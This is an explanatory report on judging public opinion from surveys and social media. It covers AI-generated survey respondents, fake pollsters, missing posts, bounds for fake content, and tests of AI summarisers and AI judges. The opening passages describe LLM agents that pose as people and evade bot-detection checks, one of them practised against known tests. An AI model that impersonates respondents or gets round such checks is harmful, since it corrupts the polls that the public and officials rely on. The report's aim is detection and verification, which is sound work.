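AI respondents are a newer problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys. It gives each fake respondent an age, income and education, keeps track of earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. In 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents, the program failed ten times.

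Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so this mainly shows how close the race was. Adding 52 fake opponents to an evenly split poll of 1,600 would lower support from 50% to 48.4%. That could change who leads in an election poll, but it would barely affect a check on a report that is wrong by 50 points.

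In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a survey platform, where an agent needs an account history and must get past checks on devices and behaviour. They also point out that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can test it. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

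Later evidence suggests that the risk depends heavily on the source of respondents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and few people. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (reached through CloudResearch), compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Each platform's sample had only 76 to 205 respondents, and some failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text.

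One agent evaded every test it attempted, but its designer knew the tests in advance and could practise against them. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably doubt that fraudsters could make money this way. The cost would be less of an obstacle for someone who wanted to change a poll's result. 52 responses would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need accounts that the pollster happened to select.

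The council can avoid most of this risk by using a sample that people can't volunteer for. Westwood considers polls that dial random telephone numbers or write to random addresses likely to be immune. A standing panel can also work if its organisers recruit it that way. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed adults from such a panel online and by telephone between 29 July and 10 August. The remaining danger is fraud by people. Natalia Pinzón, who has studied the integrity of survey data, raises coordinated human fraud as part of a broader problem in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

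Some polls have no respondents. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes Median Strategies, an operation run by a 21-year-old recent graduate who invented results for two races. Its fake poll for Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won by half a point. In Los Angeles, Mayor Karen Bass cited another of its polls as evidence of momentum, then deleted the post.

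Wedgewood Polls lasted longer. The New York Times cited about 15 of its polls between June and October 2026, according to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026). Wedgewood had answered the newspaper's questions about its staff, samples and funding. The polling site FiftyPlusOne had also reviewed Wedgewood's methods and confirmed that one of Wedgewood's two named pollsters had worked in the industry. On 15 October, Wedgewood gave the site what it presented as raw data. The site investigated, asked for comment on 20 October, and received an admission the same day (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*).

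A convincing description of a poll's methods is therefore not enough. The council should ask for the individual responses and confirm with the fieldwork company that the interviews took place, or commission its own survey. It also shouldn't ask a chatbot to find the comparison poll. Innovating for the Public Good monitored seven AI and search services during the midterms and found Wedgewood's polls in answers about 15 races (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026).

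These are reasons to choose the survey carefully, but they don't make posts a better measure of public opinion. A collection of posts has the same flaw as a forged poll, since neither comes from interviews with a random sample.

### Checking which posts are missing

An analyst can test a corpus by comparing what ordinary accounts see with what the research API returns, as Bekavac and Mayer did for Instagram and TikTok. Their recording program is open source and saves each post when the platform recommends it, so later deletions don't remove it from the comparison. The accounts should follow different people and interests, because a platform may show a cyclist and a van driver very different posts.

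The share of posts missing matters less than whether the people who wrote them hold different opinions. Suppose 400 posts about the charge are visible to the accounts, and the API returns 300.

| Posts the accounts saw | Number | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by the API | 300 | 45% |
| Missing from the API | 100 | 30% |
| All | 400 | 41% |

The API overstates support by about 4 points. If 45% of the missing posts had also been in favour, losing a quarter of the posts would not have changed the overall share in favour, though it might still have removed a rare argument.

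This comparison can't detect posts that were never collected, so the analyst should also vary how they collect posts. Requesting the same posts a month later shows which ones have gone. Searching with different words can show whether the first search favoured one side, as the search for "road tax" did. Collecting from a second platform shows whether a finding is specific to the first, as long as the report gives each platform's figure separately.

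### Setting limits on the effect of fake posts

Suppose 55% of all posts oppose the charge, and the analyst thinks that up to 20% of posts may be fake but doesn't know which ones. Out of 100 posts, 55 are opposed and 45 aren't. If all 20 fakes are opposed, the genuine posts consist of 35 opposed and 45 others, so opposition is 35 ÷ 80, or about 44%. If none of the fakes are opposed, it is 55 ÷ 80, or about 69%. In general:

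lowest possible opposition = (share opposed − share fake) ÷ (1 − share fake)

highest possible opposition = share opposed ÷ (1 − share fake)

If the first result is below zero, the lower limit is zero, and if the second is above 100%, the upper limit is 100%. A smaller share of fakes always gives a range inside this one, so the limits hold for any share of fakes up to 20%.

The range of 44% to 69% doesn't support a claim that most genuine posts oppose the charge. That claim holds for any mixture of fakes only if opposition among all posts exceeds 50% plus half the possible share of fakes. If 20% of posts could be fake, opposition must exceed 60%.

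These limits become very wide when fakes are common. In the British vaping consultation, about 77% of the answers to the question on disposable vapes came from suspected bots, and 81.3% of all the answers opposed restrictions. The formulas give a range of about 18% to 100% for opposition among genuine respondents. The government's figure of 18% is at the bottom of that range because almost every suspected bot opposed restrictions. Officials could get a useful figure only by identifying the suspect responses.

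If a detector flags particular posts, the analyst can report the result with and without them. Suppose 550 of 1,000 posts are opposed, and the detector flags 200 posts, 150 of them opposed. Opposition is 55% with the flagged posts and 50% (400 of 800) without them. Readers need both figures because the detector will have flagged some real people and missed some fakes. They also need the wider range, unless the analyst has good evidence about how often the detector is wrong.

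### Planting opinions at known shares

An analyst can test what a model leaves out by adding opinions whose frequency is known. The analyst starts with 1,000 real posts and chooses a plausible demand that none of them makes, such as an exemption for the mobile library. People then write posts that make this demand in different words. The analyst replaces 20 randomly chosen originals with 20 of these, so that 2% of posts make the demand, and has the model summarise the new set. The analyst repeats this 20 times with different swaps, then does the same at higher shares.

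| Share of posts with the planted demand | Summaries that mention it, out of 20 | Average share stated in those summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 2% | 5 | 3% |
| 10% | 19 | 14% |
| 30% | 20 | 41% |

This hypothetical model usually omits a demand that appears in 2% of posts, and it exaggerates common ones. If its summary doesn't mention carers, a council should not conclude that no carers wrote in. The row for 0% also matters, because a model that mentions the mobile library when no post does must be making the demand up.

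Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the model's failure rate. Even if the model mentions the demand in all of them, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The same method can reveal more specific faults. The analyst can word the planted demand politely and then angrily to see whether the model drops or softens the angry version. The analyst can also attribute all 50 planted posts to one account, and then to 50 different accounts, to see whether the model reports one person's repeated posts as the view of many people.

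Planted posts are likely to be clearer than real ones, so the test probably makes the model look better than it is. Posts borrowed from a discussion in another town would be more realistic, as long as nothing in them reveals where they came from.

The analyst should keep the test set and use it again whenever the model changes. Neumann and colleagues ran a similar check with harmless claims that are obviously true or false, such as "A circle is round". A model's ratings of how harmful these claims are should stay low and stable, but GPT-3.5's ratings shifted by up to about half a point between versions.

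### Rerunning the summary and tracing its claims

Models can give different answers to the same request, so the analyst should first run the summary several times without changing anything to see how much the results vary. The analyst can then shuffle the posts, reword the prompt and try models from other companies. If the complaint about shift workers appears in 14 of 15 summaries, it probably doesn't depend on the order of the posts or the choice of model. If it appears in three, it may still be real, but the council shouldn't treat it as a main finding.

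In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) use four terms for evaluating a model. *Reliability* is consistency across repeated runs, *sensitivity* is the effect of changing the prompt, input or model, *validity* is whether the model is doing the intended task, and *performance* is how well it does that task. A model that always treats angry posts as opposition would be reliable but not valid. Rerunning it would never expose the mistake, and neither would comparing it with other models that make the same one.

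Reading a sample of the posts can expose a miscount. The analyst breaks the summary into separate claims and has a program list the posts behind each one. Suppose one claim is that 300 of 1,000 posts complain about cost. A person reads 50 of the 300 at random and agrees with 45, which suggests that about 270 are correctly listed. The person also reads 50 of the 700 unlisted posts at random and finds six more complaints, which suggests about 84 among the 700. The better estimate is therefore about 354. Someone who checked only the listed posts would have concluded that the model had counted too many complaints, when it had counted too few.

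This test starts from the claims in the summary, so it can't find opinions that the summary omits. To find those, someone needs to read a random sample of all the posts before seeing the summary, write down the opinions in them, and then check whether the summary includes them.

### Asking the people whose opinions were summarised

Contributors can judge better than anyone else whether a summary includes what they meant. A council could ask people who commented on the road charge to rate the summary for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy, as DeliberationBank's raters did. Unlike those raters, they would have written some of the comments being summarized.

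The council should choose contributors at random and invite extra people from small groups. Asking contributors whether they hold minority opinions is not enough. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, there was less than 10% overlap between the people who believed they held minority opinions and those whose answers a program picked out as unusual. Some people who thought their opinions were unusual had written common ones, such as that the effect of tariffs was uncertain. One person the program picked out used AI to help ferment kombucha but didn't claim to hold a minority opinion.

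People may like a summary because it favours their side, so the council should also ask a factual question: "Does the summary include your main point?" People who still care about the issue will be more likely to reply. Some may also use chatbots to write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of them used chatbots.

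This test works well for consultations, which often collect contact details. It is much harder to do with social media posts, whose authors may be anonymous and may not welcome a message from the council.

### Why a model makes a weak judge

Another model's ratings of the summary may not match people's, though they would be far cheaper to get. DeliberationBank gave models the same opinions, summaries and instructions as its human raters. On each of the four qualities, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's was below 0.4. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged only about 0.20 across them.

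The small model that the researchers trained as a judge did better, but its correlation with 900 human judgments it had not seen was still weak, at about 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in one set of ratings is explained by the other, which here is about 23%. Even a second person wouldn't predict someone's rating perfectly, but a council couldn't rely on this judge to tell whether a summary had represented a particular resident.

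*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reports a correlation of 0.70 between two rankings of five summarising models, one based on people's average scores and the other on the judge's. This doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on individual ratings, which are harder to predict than averages because averaging cancels out many individual errors. With only five models, the correlation would be exactly 0.70 if the judge moved one model down two places and two others up one place each. A random ranking would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The judge had also learned from ratings of summaries by the same five models, so the figure doesn't show how well it would rank new ones.

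Newer models may be better judges, but an analyst would need human ratings to find out. A model that judges summaries may also miss the same things as the model that wrote them. If both treat a bereavement as a minor detail, the judge won't flag that it is missing. In the task force's report, Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers not to rely solely on language models to evaluate language models' work. It is safer to use a model as Small and colleagues proposed for Polis, only to pick out comments that a summary covers poorly so that people can read them.

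### What existing standards ask for

Researchers already have names for many of these errors. In the framework that Sen and colleagues adapted from polling, residents who don't use a platform cause *platform coverage error*. A search that finds "road charge" but misses "road tax" causes *trace selection error* (a trace is a record of something a person did online, such as a post). Wrongly guessing posters' ages causes *user augmentation error*. These shared names help analysts document and compare the weaknesses of different studies. But the framework deals with measurement and predates today's language models, so it is less useful for checking a summary that counts opinions correctly and then leaves some out.

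AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which members amended in June 2026, covers studies of social media posts as well as surveys. Researchers must immediately disclose who paid for a study, where the posts came from, the dates they cover, and the rules for including or excluding them. They must also describe any screening for bots and fabricated profiles, or state that they took no steps to ensure data quality. If they used AI, they must disclose what they used it for and how people checked its output.

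The code also restricts the words "poll" and "survey" to data that come mainly from human respondents. An analyst who asks a model to answer as 1,000 imaginary residents therefore shouldn't call the result a poll. AAPOR used to review the code every five years but will now do so more often because AI is developing so quickly, according to its summary of the changes (AAPOR, 2026).

These rules bind only members, and many of the companies that summarise posts may not be members. Polling organisations can also voluntarily make a public pledge of openness through AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, which asks them for recent reports every two years to confirm that they are keeping it. Disclosure helps only if it is true, and Wedgewood's description of its methods was false.

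The code also doesn't specifically require the number of accounts behind the posts, an estimate of how many posts are missing, or the result with suspected fakes excluded, all of which readers of an opinion summary need.

### A minimum disclosure for one short report

Suppose an association of town-centre shops publishes this claim: "Local people are overwhelmingly against the road charge, which they say is unfair to shift workers." The association should publish at least the following details with that claim.

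| What to disclose | Details for this report |
|---|---|
| Who paid and who did the work | The shops' association paid, and a consultant did the analysis |
| Whose opinions it describes | People who posted publicly on X, not all residents |
| Dates and collection | Posts from 1 to 14 October, collected through X's API on 15 October |
| Search and exclusions | Posts containing "road charge", "road tax" or "toll" and the town's name, without reposts |
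| Posts and accounts | 2,000 posts from 640 accounts; 62% of posts and 53% of accounts opposed |
| Missing posts | The corpus contained 129 of 150 relevant posts that test accounts had seen |
| Suspected fakes | 200 posts, 160 of them opposed; opposition is 60% without them, and between 58% and 69% if up to a tenth of all posts are fake |
| What AI did | A named version of a model labelled each post and drafted the summary; the prompts are available on request |
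| What people checked | Two people labelled 300 random posts, and the model agreed with them on 93%; in tests, it usually omitted opinions found in 2% of posts |
| Evidence for each claim | A list of the posts behind it; 180 posts, or 9%, called the charge unfair to shift workers |
| Comparison with residents | None, because no survey has asked them |

With these details, readers could see that the original sentence claims too much. The evidence would support this version: "Of 2,000 posts on X about the road charge in early October, 62% opposed it, or 60% excluding suspected fakes. Counting each account once, 53% were opposed. About one post in eleven called the charge unfair to shift workers. We don't know what residents as a whole think."
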